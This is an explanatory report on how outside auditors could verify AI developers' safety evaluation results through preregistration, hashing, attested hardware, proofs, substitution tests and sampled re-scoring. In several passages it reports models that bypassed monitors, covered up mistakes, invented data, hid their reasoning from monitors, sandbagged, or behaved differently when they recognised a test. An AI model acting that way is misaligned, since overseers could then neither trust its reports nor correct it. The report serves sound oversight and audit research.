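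In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior by its models, such as covering up mistakes or inventing data. Soon afterwards, Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and other restrictions. The difference between these figures does not show that OpenAI hid all but six incidents, because the larger figure covers two companies and comes from unnamed sources. Most of the incidents reportedly came from internal safety tests and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

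OpenAI also did not present the six incidents as a count. Its criteria, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, favour examples that teach something, such as a new way of evading oversight, so the thousandth case of a familiar problem could go unpublished. To tell whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, readers need a fixed definition of an incident, the number of tasks the models attempted, and some idea of how much the monitoring misses.

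### How completely developers document their evaluations

A reader can allow for different conditions only if the developer describes them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside testers. They scored each topic in a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

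| Topic | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the test covered | 1.25 |
| How the testers ran it | 1.15 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| The testers' access to the model, and their resources | 0.35 |
| How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the testers were chosen and paid. Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for that topic.

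*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study a year later, found bigger gaps. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum needed to run the test again, such as the limit on answer length. At least one such item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. For these pairs, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

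These numbers may make developers look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers drew on existing databases and leaderboards, so they could have missed a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long technical report. The contrast with outside testers is also based on a small and probably atypical set of models.

Independent comparison is rare as well. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues did not adjust that threshold for sampling error, so some of these differences will be due to chance, particularly on short tests.

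*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, few readers could tell whether a difference between results was due to chance.

### Has any developer deliberately under-reported a safety result?

No publicly known case establishes this. For most of the gaps described here, different conditions, selective reporting or last-minute corrections are a sufficient explanation.

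The closest thing to an admission of misreporting concerns Llama 4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which were too high. Reports in 2025 accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version that differed from the one it released. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. This is evidence that a large developer may misstate a result when it gains from doing so, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so with a safety test.

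*AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an IBTimes UK article that also relays Axios, describes staff concerns about internal models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well only because it is being tested, the developer can honestly report a misbehaviour rate that is too low.

The lack of a proven case of deliberate under-reporting is weak evidence that developers report their safety results honestly. To find such a case, an outsider would need the transcripts, including those from runs the developer chose not to publish, and outsiders seldom get them.

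## Can the auditor know that the records are complete and genuine?

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. Suppose again that an AI developer declares 60 successes in 200 runs on a set of hacking tasks. An auditor draws 50 of the 200 transcripts at random, rescores them and finds every score correct. The declared success rate of 30% could still be misleading.

The developer may have made 400 runs and listed the 200 with the fewest successes. It may have edited some transcripts before the draw to make successes look like failures. Or the transcripts may be genuine but come from a smaller model than the one named, or from the right model with poor tools. To rule these out, the auditor needs a complete list of runs, records that nobody can change unnoticed, and evidence of which model and software produced them.

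### Registering evaluations in advance

If a developer registers each evaluation with an outside body before running it, it can't drop an unfavourable result unnoticed, because the register will show an evaluation with no result. The entry should name the tasks, the model version, the harness, the number of runs and the scoring rule. It should also give the grounds for excluding a run, such as a server crash. The checklist from Reuel and colleagues includes a plan of this kind, with a verifiable date and criteria for leaving out tasks.

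*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, also covers how developers interpret their results. A developer must say which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that has registered 40% as the threshold for danger will find it harder to explain away a score of 45%.

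*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict use of registration. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 test configurations and rules for excluding answers. They tested six models released after that date, so nobody could have tried the tests on those models first and registered only the tests that gave a convenient result.

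A developer has its own model long before anyone else does, so a registration date is weaker evidence that it hadn't already run the experiment. Requiring registration before the final training run ends could help, because the finished model wouldn't exist yet, but the developer could still experiment on earlier versions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers also ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

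Plans sometimes have to change. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its protocol and then listed its departures from it. A developer could likewise record changes in dated amendments. If the developer gives neither a result nor an explanation for a registered evaluation, the auditor should count that evaluation as unfavourable, as with missing paperwork in a company audit.

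### Comparing the list with independent traces

A register can't reveal an evaluation that the developer never entered. But running a model takes computing time, which leaves traces in server logs and on invoices. Similarly, winch sensors on fishing boats in British Columbia show hauls that a skipper left out of the log.

To find missing runs, the auditor should draw the sample from the traces and look for each item in the developer's register, because a sample drawn from the register can't include runs that were left out of it. Suppose the auditor draws 59 jobs at random from the log of the computers that run the model. If all 59 are either registered evaluations or work with another documented purpose, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the jobs in the log are unexplained.

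Comparing totals is a much weaker check. Suppose a developer uses a million hours of chip time a month and its records balance to within 1%, or 10,000 hours. An evaluation with 200 runs, each using eight chips for an hour, takes 1,600 hours of chip time. Its omission from the records could go unnoticed within that discrepancy, as the loss of 8 kg of plutonium can at a large fuel plant. A log that numbers every job is more useful because a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

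Some traces are also more independent of the developer than others. A cloud company's invoice is fairly independent of the developer that rents its computers, but a developer with its own data centre keeps its own logs. A log may also record that a job ran but not why. If a job is labelled "engineering test", the auditor has to examine the job itself to find out whether it was an evaluation, so the developer would have to open some of its most confidential work to inspection. It is uncertain how well such reconciliation would work at an AI developer.

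### Fixing the records with a fingerprint

Once a transcript is on the list, the developer can commit to it with a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the auditor can later hash the transcript they receive and see whether the hashes match.

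A hash alone can't hide a count of successes in 200 runs, because anyone could hash all 201 possible values and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by attaching a long random number, called a salt, to the count before hashing, and revealing both later. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes salted hashes for a system in which AI models grade one another's answers. The hash fixes each grade before the grading model receives the name of the model that wrote the answer.

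A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to many transcripts by publishing one hash. The developer hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root. Eight transcripts give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

Suppose the auditor draws transcript 3 of the eight. The developer hands over that transcript, the hash of transcript 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. The auditor hashes transcript 3, joins the result with the hash of transcript 4 and hashes the pair. Repeating this step with the combined hash of 1 and 2, and then with that of 5 to 8, should give the published root. A list of eight transcripts requires three extra hashes, a list of 200 requires eight, and a list of a million requires 20. The other transcripts stay private.

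If the developer changes ten of the 200 transcripts after publishing the root, an auditor who opens 50 at random has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. The auditor doesn't need to allow for small discrepancies, because an unchanged file always gives the same hash.

The root shows only that the transcripts haven't changed since the developer published it. If a month passes between the runs and publication, the developer has a month to edit the transcripts. The logging software should therefore hash each transcript as soon as the run ends and send the hash to someone outside the company. A false transcript can have a valid hash, so the auditor still has to check the transcript's contents.

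### A draw that neither side controls

The developer must commit to the transcripts before anyone knows which ones the auditor will open. The auditor shouldn't control the draw either, because they could pick the most embarrassing transcripts if they were hostile or the safest if they were friendly. The two sides can make the draw together in four steps.

1. The developer publishes the root and the number of transcripts.
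2. The developer and the auditor each choose a long secret number and publish its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. A published program combines the two numbers and uses the result to select the transcripts.

If at least one side chose its number at random, the other can't steer the selection. The side that reveals last can work out the selection first and refuse to continue, so the rules should treat a refusal by the developer as a failed audit.

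*ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the same order of steps to models that banks use in lending. The bank commits to its test data, and then a number supplied by the bank examiner selects the rows. The full design also requires a separate commitment to the model, which the working version lacks. According to the paper, a proof currently confirms that some model produced the reported statistic, but the examiner can't independently check that it was the model the bank disclosed.

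### Was it the model the developer named?

A model consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers, so a developer can commit to a model by publishing the file's hash. The auditor then needs evidence that the computer used those weights, both in the evaluation and when serving customers. Attested hardware, cryptographic proofs and statistical tests can provide this evidence, though some require far more resources than others.

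#### Attested hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a chip mentioned earlier. The developer loads its encrypted model weights, the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and testing software, and neither can see what the other has loaded. The chip runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, software and questions. The statement goes into a public log, and customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

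The paper's prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a sealed environment on ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the kind normally used for AI. According to the paper's table, the sealed version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times is for processors without the sealed environment.

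The prototype also had to use a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a similar drop would make the full model look safer than it is, even though the signed statement would be accurate for the compressed model.

Newer GPUs have their own sealed environments, which slow processing much less. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that an H100 chip produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% fewer with a single request. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on the same type of chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported a loss on a later generation of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work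 for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the slowdown no longer looks like the main obstacle.

Everyone has to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have found ways to attack sealed environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on chips from several makers so that users can choose which one to believe, but each additional chip is another place from which the weights could leak. Attestation also doesn't show that the list of runs is complete. A developer could run an attested evaluation ten times and publish only the lowest score, unless every result reaches the public log automatically.

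#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that developers publish proofs that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on public data. The developer's computer rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. It then generates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the developer has values that satisfy all the equations without revealing the secret ones.

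Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported times, which are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware.

| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through the model, for a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
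| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 270 million | At least 0.7 seconds per token |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's performance on inputs the auditor chose, 512 tokens | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

An evaluation with 200 runs of 50,000 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens. At DeepProve's best speed for the model in the table, which is tiny by current standards, proving them all would take about 81 days. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That speed would cut the time to about two days. A spot audit would shorten this at either speed, because the developer would need to prove only the 50 sampled transcripts.

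Of these systems, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is the closest to an audited evaluation, because the auditor chooses the inputs after the developer has committed to the weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. But the prototype ran on synthetic data and proves only a single pass through the model. A hacking test may involve thousands of passes, as well as tools outside the model.

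*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a spot audit to a neural network's calculation. The network works in layers, calculating each value from values in the previous layer. The provider commits to all the values with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output value, asks for the values used to calculate it, and recalculates it with the correct weights. The verifier then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

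Checking isolated values at random worked poorly because the differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers. Following a path from output to input solved this. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this method always detected a model that behaved very differently, and it cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method gives weaker assurance than a full proof and reveals some of the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it where many repeated checks, or penalties for getting caught, can make up for each check's lower certainty.

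#### Statistical tests

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can compare the copy's behaviour with the service's. The re-running method from the section on tolerances needs about 300 tokens to recognise a model with heavily compressed weights. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider saves a short summary of the model's internal values for each token, and two tokens were then enough for nearly perfect detection. The auditor can use these summaries to check the model's calculations, but not how the provider chose each token from the results.

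Many services return only text, and tests on text alone do not reliably detect model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper also tried an earlier statistical test on a provider that used a compressed model for a fifth of its answers. The test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag a provider that made no substitutions.

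As with re-running, allowing for the different settings that honest providers use makes substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported better detection than earlier methods. But *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried an adapted version of that test on a provider that used a cheaper model for 10% of 200 requests. The adapted test detected nothing once the threshold allowed for 16 to 19 honest settings.

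The company's own test, also called API-TAIL, scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look odd. On 26 services that appeared honest, its false alarm probability was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and used a few minutes of GPU time. The table gives the detection probability for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary user requests.

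| Model secretly used instead | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model served by two different hosts, so detection can depend on how a host serves the substitute as well as on which model it is. At 10% substitution, doubling the number of requests to 400 left the detection probability in the last row at zero. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that no substitution occurred, unless the auditor knows which substitutes the test can detect.

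Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated whether companies that resell access to well-known models without authorisation were substituting other models. They tested 24 endpoints, each giving access to one model through one of three resellers. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The study tested resellers, not developers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that such checks provide evidence of a model's identity but don't prove it. A service could also pass the check and switch models the next day.

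A determined provider can defeat an audit that relies only on evidence the provider supplies. The auditor therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as a chip maker's signature or a copy of the model's weights on the auditor's own computer. If the weights are secret, someone would have to give the auditor access to them.

### What no check of the records can reach

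Even a complete set of genuine transcripts from the right model shows only the capabilities that the evaluation elicited. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. An auditor can use a hash to confirm which harness the developer used, but not to determine whether a better one would have changed the results.

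Some models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Researchers study this with "password-locked" models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. An earlier study found that changing a model's internal values while it runs failed to bring out such hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a more precise version of this technique works as well as further training. A published score can therefore become too low when someone finds a better way to test the model, even if the model and the records haven't changed.

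A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The leading models did well above chance. Four open models would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 78–81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Transcripts sometimes show that a model suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in which the model mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. An auditor who read 50 of those transcripts would expect to find four or five with such remarks. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) covers this problem and describes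 mixed evidence on how much recognition matters. In one study, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while in another it had little effect on their answers. An auditor therefore can't simply correct a score for the share of transcripts that mention a test.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators should be able to examine a model's internal workings, which might reveal dangerous abilities that its answers don't. They acknowledge that even developers only partly understand those workings. Such an examination could supplement an audit of the records, but it would be a separate investigation, and its methods are still developing.

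Finally, the test may not measure the risk that people care about. Suppose each of the 40 hacking tasks would take an expert an hour, while the attack that a regulator fears would take a skilled team several weeks. The 30% success rate could be completely accurate and still provide little evidence about that attack. In their checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask developers to define what a test measures and which claim about the model it supports. Judging whether the tasks support the claim takes someone who understands real attacks, however many transcripts the auditor reads.

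## How would a spot audit of reported AI evaluation results work?

Suppose an AI developer runs a hacking test 1,000 times on a new model and reports 80 successes, a rate of 8%, but the model actually succeeded 120 times, a rate of 12%. Then 40 of the 920 recorded failures were really successes. The developer's own safety rules require extra safeguards once the rate reaches 10%, so the errors hide the need for them.

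A spot audit of this figure could have seven steps.

1. The developer gives the auditor a list of all the safety results it will report, with the number of runs, the conditions and the scoring rule for each.
2. The developer commits to the transcripts, for example by publishing a hash.
3. The auditor publishes the decision rule, which sets the number of checks and the number of errors that will raise an alarm.
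4. The two sides draw the sample together, so that neither can steer it.
5. The auditor checks the sampled items.
6. If the errors reach the alarm line, the auditor escalates to a fuller check.
7. The auditor publishes a statement of what the audit covered and found.

The auditor sets the decision rule before drawing the sample, because an auditor who chose it afterwards could fit it to the errors. Each step uses established methods, but the full sequence is a proposal. No developer or auditor appears to have published an audit that follows it from start to finish.

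### Precedents for the separate steps

The closest precedents come from tests of computer speed, such as MLPerf, which compares how fast different companies' systems run AI models. Companies upload their results in encrypted form and confirm them as final, so nobody can adjust a figure after seeing a competitor's. They keep the original logs of some tests in case reviewers ask for them, and each company must review at least one other company's submission. If someone disputes a published result and the objection passes a first screening, the organisers appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

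*MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes audits in which every measurement submitted for phones was repeated. The auditors built each company's app, installed it on a phone restored to factory settings and measured its speed and accuracy. A result was valid if the auditors' figure came within 5% of the submitted one. *The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023), a test for databases, requires the auditor to perform the run and sign an attestation letter that appears with the full report.

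A 5% margin works for phones because their speed varies little from one measurement to the next. A success rate of 8% over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, which is more than a tenth of the rate. If an honest developer repeated all 1,000 runs, the second result would fall within 5% of the first less than a third of the time. An audit of success rates therefore needs a margin that allows for chance variation.

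### Three depths of check

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Applies the stated scoring rule to stored transcripts | Wrong scores, cheating, refusals, broken tools | Invented transcripts, a substituted model, weak elicitation |
| Re-running | Repeats the tasks under the reported conditions | A result that does not reproduce, whatever the cause | Weak elicitation, because the new runs copy it |
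| Fresh elicitation | Runs the tasks with the auditor's own prompts, tools and effort | Abilities that the developer's test did not bring out | Abilities that the auditor does not bring out either |

#### Re-scoring

The auditor should sample mainly from the 920 recorded failures, because the missing successes are among them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 false entries, the auditor needs to check 67 recorded failures by the detection formula, or 65 by the exact calculation.

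Reviewers will overlook some errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this when calculating how many clean transcripts are needed to rule out a flaw in more than 5% of transcripts. The calculation gave about 75 for human reviewers, assumed to spot 80% of flaws, and about 120 for an AI scanner, assumed to spot half. The same assumptions raise the 67 checks in the hacking example to 83 for human reviewers and 133 for the scanner.

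A correctly scored failure can also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The researchers first read failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that one model kept refusing to work. They then searched the logs and found that it had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It had mostly sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve those tasks. An auditor should therefore count refusals separately, because a model that refuses in a test may comply with a differently worded request.

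The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its manual review lacked a sampling procedure that would put a limit on how common each problem was. Reviewing a random sample of the recorded failures would provide that limit.

#### Re-running

Re-running takes many more checks, because the outcome of each new run depends partly on luck. In 67 fresh runs, a model with a true success rate of 8% would succeed about five times, and one with a rate of 12% about eight times. Chance could easily produce that difference. In 600 fresh runs, the expected numbers of successes are 48 and 72, with standard deviations of about 7 and 8. Raising an alarm at 59 or more successes then keeps the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss both near 5%.

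Re-scoring avoids this problem because the developer and the auditor look at the same run. Luck affected whether the model succeeded, but the transcript shows the outcome, and a correct score must match it. If scoring is perfect, an honest developer never records a success as a failure, so a single such record is enough to justify suspicion. A new run can't show that a particular record is wrong, because a model may well solve a task today that it failed last month.

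The figure of 600 also depends on the reported 8% being the exact rate, but that 8% is an estimate from 1,000 runs and has its own sampling error. Allowing for this error raises the number of fresh runs needed to about 1,500. If the developer had made only 600 runs instead of 1,000, no number of fresh runs would be enough at these error probabilities.

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in a test of whether a chatbot deceives its users. An AI judge found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had followed the rules in 82% of 120 conversations. When the same judge scored the same transcripts five more times, the result stayed between 81% and 83%. When the researchers generated new conversations from the same scenarios, the result ranged from 82% to 87%.

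Tests with few scenarios can vary much more. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (*When No Benchmark Exists*, 2026) ran an eight-scenario safety test ten times on each model. For models with their safety training intact, a single run's score typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The average of nine runs was typically within 0.9 points, though partly because those nine were among the ten. An auditor who repeated such a test once and got a score 8 points lower would learn very little from the difference.

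Re-running is still worth the expense when the auditor doubts that the transcripts are genuine or complete, since re-scoring can't settle that.

#### Fresh elicitation

With better tools, the auditor might get the same model to succeed in 25% of runs. This would not make the reported figure false, as long as the developer had described its own tools accurately. The auditor should publish the 25% as a separate result and describe how much work it took. Otherwise, a developer could fail an audit just because the auditor spent longer on the prompts.

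The gap counts against a developer that promised strong elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to use prompt engineering, further training and software tools to avoid underestimating its models. The review scored that developer 25% on outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the developer sought outside input only when it saw fit.

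A developer can make fresh elicitation easier by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since refusals can hide dangerous abilities from testers. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, the developers themselves tested "abliterated" versions, which are modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They also gave the release candidates to outside evaluators before publication, including a Swiss government laboratory that tested for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks.

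### Allowing for errors in scoring

Honest records contain mistakes too. A scoring program might reject a correct password because of a stray space. Suppose each failure an honest developer records has a 1% chance of being wrong. An auditor who checked 67 of these failures and raised the alarm at the first error would accuse this developer 49% of the time.

A larger sample with a higher alarm line works better. If the auditor checks 200 recorded failures, on average an honest developer will have two wrong ones and the developer in the example will have almost nine. The table gives exact probabilities, calculated from the binomial distribution for the honest developer and from the hypergeometric distribution for the developer in the example, who has 40 wrong failures among 920.

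| Recorded failures checked | Alarm at | False alarm probability | Chance of missing the 40 wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 error | 49% | 5% |
| 200 | 5 errors | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 200 | 6 errors | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| 260 | 7 errors | 1.7% | 3.7% |

Raising an alarm at six errors suits an audit that could end in a public accusation, and 60 more checks would cut the chance of a miss by almost two thirds. These figures are based on a total of 40 successes wrongly reported as failures, including honest mistakes. If the developer had hidden 40 successes in addition to its honest mistakes, the chance of a miss with 200 checks and an alarm at six errors would be about 3%.

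#### Blind reviewers

Reviewers who know that the developer recorded every sampled run as a failure may be inclined to agree, so the auditor can mix in some recorded successes and hide all the original scores. This also tests the reviewers, because those who fail to recognise known successes will miss hidden ones too. It can also uncover failures that were recorded as successes. According to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), code that an AI agent wrote for real software projects often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

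Yang and colleagues checked a program that scored whether AI models could reproduce the original fix for a software bug. Two partly blinded researchers independently labelled a stratified sample of the models' answers, without knowing which came from the public benchmark and which from the comparison problems. From these labels, the team could not establish that the program recognised enough genuine reproductions. They had decided beforehand to treat an inconclusive check as a failed one, so they drew no conclusions from the program's scores.

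*ReproBridge* (2026) uses the opposite rule. In its experiments, AI agents try to reproduce results from machine-learning papers, and a separate AI auditor traces each number back to the script that produced it. If the auditor is unsure whether a result is genuine, it accepts the result. This may be reasonable for measuring how often agents succeed, but it would be risky in an audit of a developer with a reason to under-report, because confusing or incomplete records would help the developer pass.

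#### Results that depend on judgment

Raising an alarm at six errors in 200 makes sense only if competent scorers nearly always agree. They will usually agree on whether a model found a hidden password. In the deception test by Fogliato and colleagues, however, two AI judges gave overall results of 80% and 82% but disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts. At that rate, they would disagree on about 43 of 200 transcripts even if nobody had misreported anything. A third judge's overall result for the same transcripts was 95%.

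For such tests, the auditor needs to use the judge and scoring instructions that the developer registered, because a different judge could produce an apparent discrepancy of 13 points in either direction. The registered judge can still be a poor one. The weakest judge that Gautam and colleagues tried gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that their strongest judge rated as serious. The auditor should therefore also have people label a small random sample to estimate the registered judge's systematic bias.

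### Runs grouped by task

Suppose the 1,000 runs are made up of 100 hacking tasks with ten runs each. The 40 runs wrongly scored as failures might all come from four tasks in which the scoring program rejects a valid answer. An auditor who draws individual transcripts at random from the whole list still has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in 67 checks.

Drawing whole tasks gives reviewers fewer tasks to learn but makes it easier to miss the faulty ones. A sample of seven tasks with ten transcripts each would include at least one of the four faulty tasks only 26% of the time. The auditor would need to draw 52 tasks, or 520 transcripts, for a 95% chance.

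Clustering also makes false alarms more likely. If honest mistakes affect whole tasks, and each task has a 1% chance of being faulty, some honest developers will have two or three faulty tasks, and therefore 20 or 30 results wrongly recorded as failures. With 200 checks and an alarm at six errors, the false alarm probability rises from 1.6% to about 11%. The sample sizes from Mohl and colleagues have the same weakness because they assume independent transcripts. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should count how many different tasks the errors come from, because six errors with one cause are much weaker evidence than six with different causes.

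The precision of an estimate from fresh runs depends on how the auditor spreads them across tasks. Suppose half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences in task difficulty. If the auditor picks 60 of the 100 tasks and runs each ten times, the 600 runs estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 240 independent runs would, because the 60 tasks may be unusually easy or hard. If the auditor instead runs all 100 tasks six times each, the 600 runs estimate it about as precisely as 1,200 independent runs would. Every task then has equal weight in both the reported and the fresh results, so differences in difficulty cancel.

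Readers may also want to know how the model would do on other hacking tasks of the same kind. The developer's 1,000 runs give only about as much information about that as 180 independent runs would, so the 95% interval around 8% extends from roughly 4% to 12%. An auditor can therefore easily prove a four-point misstatement from the records, even though it is no larger than the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of 100 tasks.

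### Sampling across many results

A developer may report 40 safety results for one model, and an auditor with limited time might pick a few and check them thoroughly. If two of the 40 are false, a random sample of eight will include at least one of them only 36% of the time (1 − 32/40 × 31/39). The auditor would have to sample 31 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of including a false one.

It is better to check a few transcripts from every result. Suppose each of the 40 results comes from 1,000 runs, scoring is perfect, and 40 of the 920 recorded failures in each of the two false results were actually successes.

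| Transcripts checked | Total | Chance of finding a wrong failure |
|---|---|---|
| 67 from each of eight results | 536 | 35% |
| 13 from each of 40 results | 520 | 68% |
| 34 from each of 40 results | 1,360 | 95% |

Spreading the checks nearly doubles the chance of detection for about the same amount of reading, but reviewers have to learn how 40 different tests work. Thirteen transcripts are also too few to show much about any one result, so the auditor would have to draw more wherever reviewers found an error.

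The auditor should always take a full sample for a score just below a threshold that would delay the model's release, because the developer gains most from lowering a score past that threshold. The auditor can then sample the remaining results thinly. A developer that knows which results always receive a full sample has less reason to falsify them, and the thin sample gives it some reason to be careful with the rest.

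### From the alarm to the published statement

Suppose the auditor finds nine wrong failures among the 200 checked. Scaling up gives about 41 wrong failures among the 920, for a corrected total of 121 successes and a rate of 12.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 9.8% to 14.5%. The safety rules set a threshold of 10%, so the sample leaves a little doubt about whether the model has crossed it.

To settle this, the auditor can escalate by re-scoring the other 720 recorded failures and all 80 recorded successes, which gives a count with no sampling error. The developer should have a chance to explain the errors at this stage. If all the successes wrongly recorded as failures contain a password with a stray space, the cause is probably a software bug. If the errors occur only in runs that someone edited by hand, the auditor will want to interview that person. The correct rate is 12% whatever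 the cause, so the extra safeguards apply.

UK AISI escalated in a similar way when it reviewed all 122 runs of its cyber tests, though an alert prompted the review rather than a random draw. Staff stopped the tests, then checked the runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

Corrections can also depend on the size of the error. MLPerf lets reviewers waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% if the company fixes it in future submissions. After publication, its rules single out results that would fall by more than 5% once corrected. In the hacking example, 2% of the reported rate would be less than two successes in 1,000 runs, so a developer and an auditor would have to agree on a wider limit in advance, or correct every figure and reserve penalties for large discrepancies.

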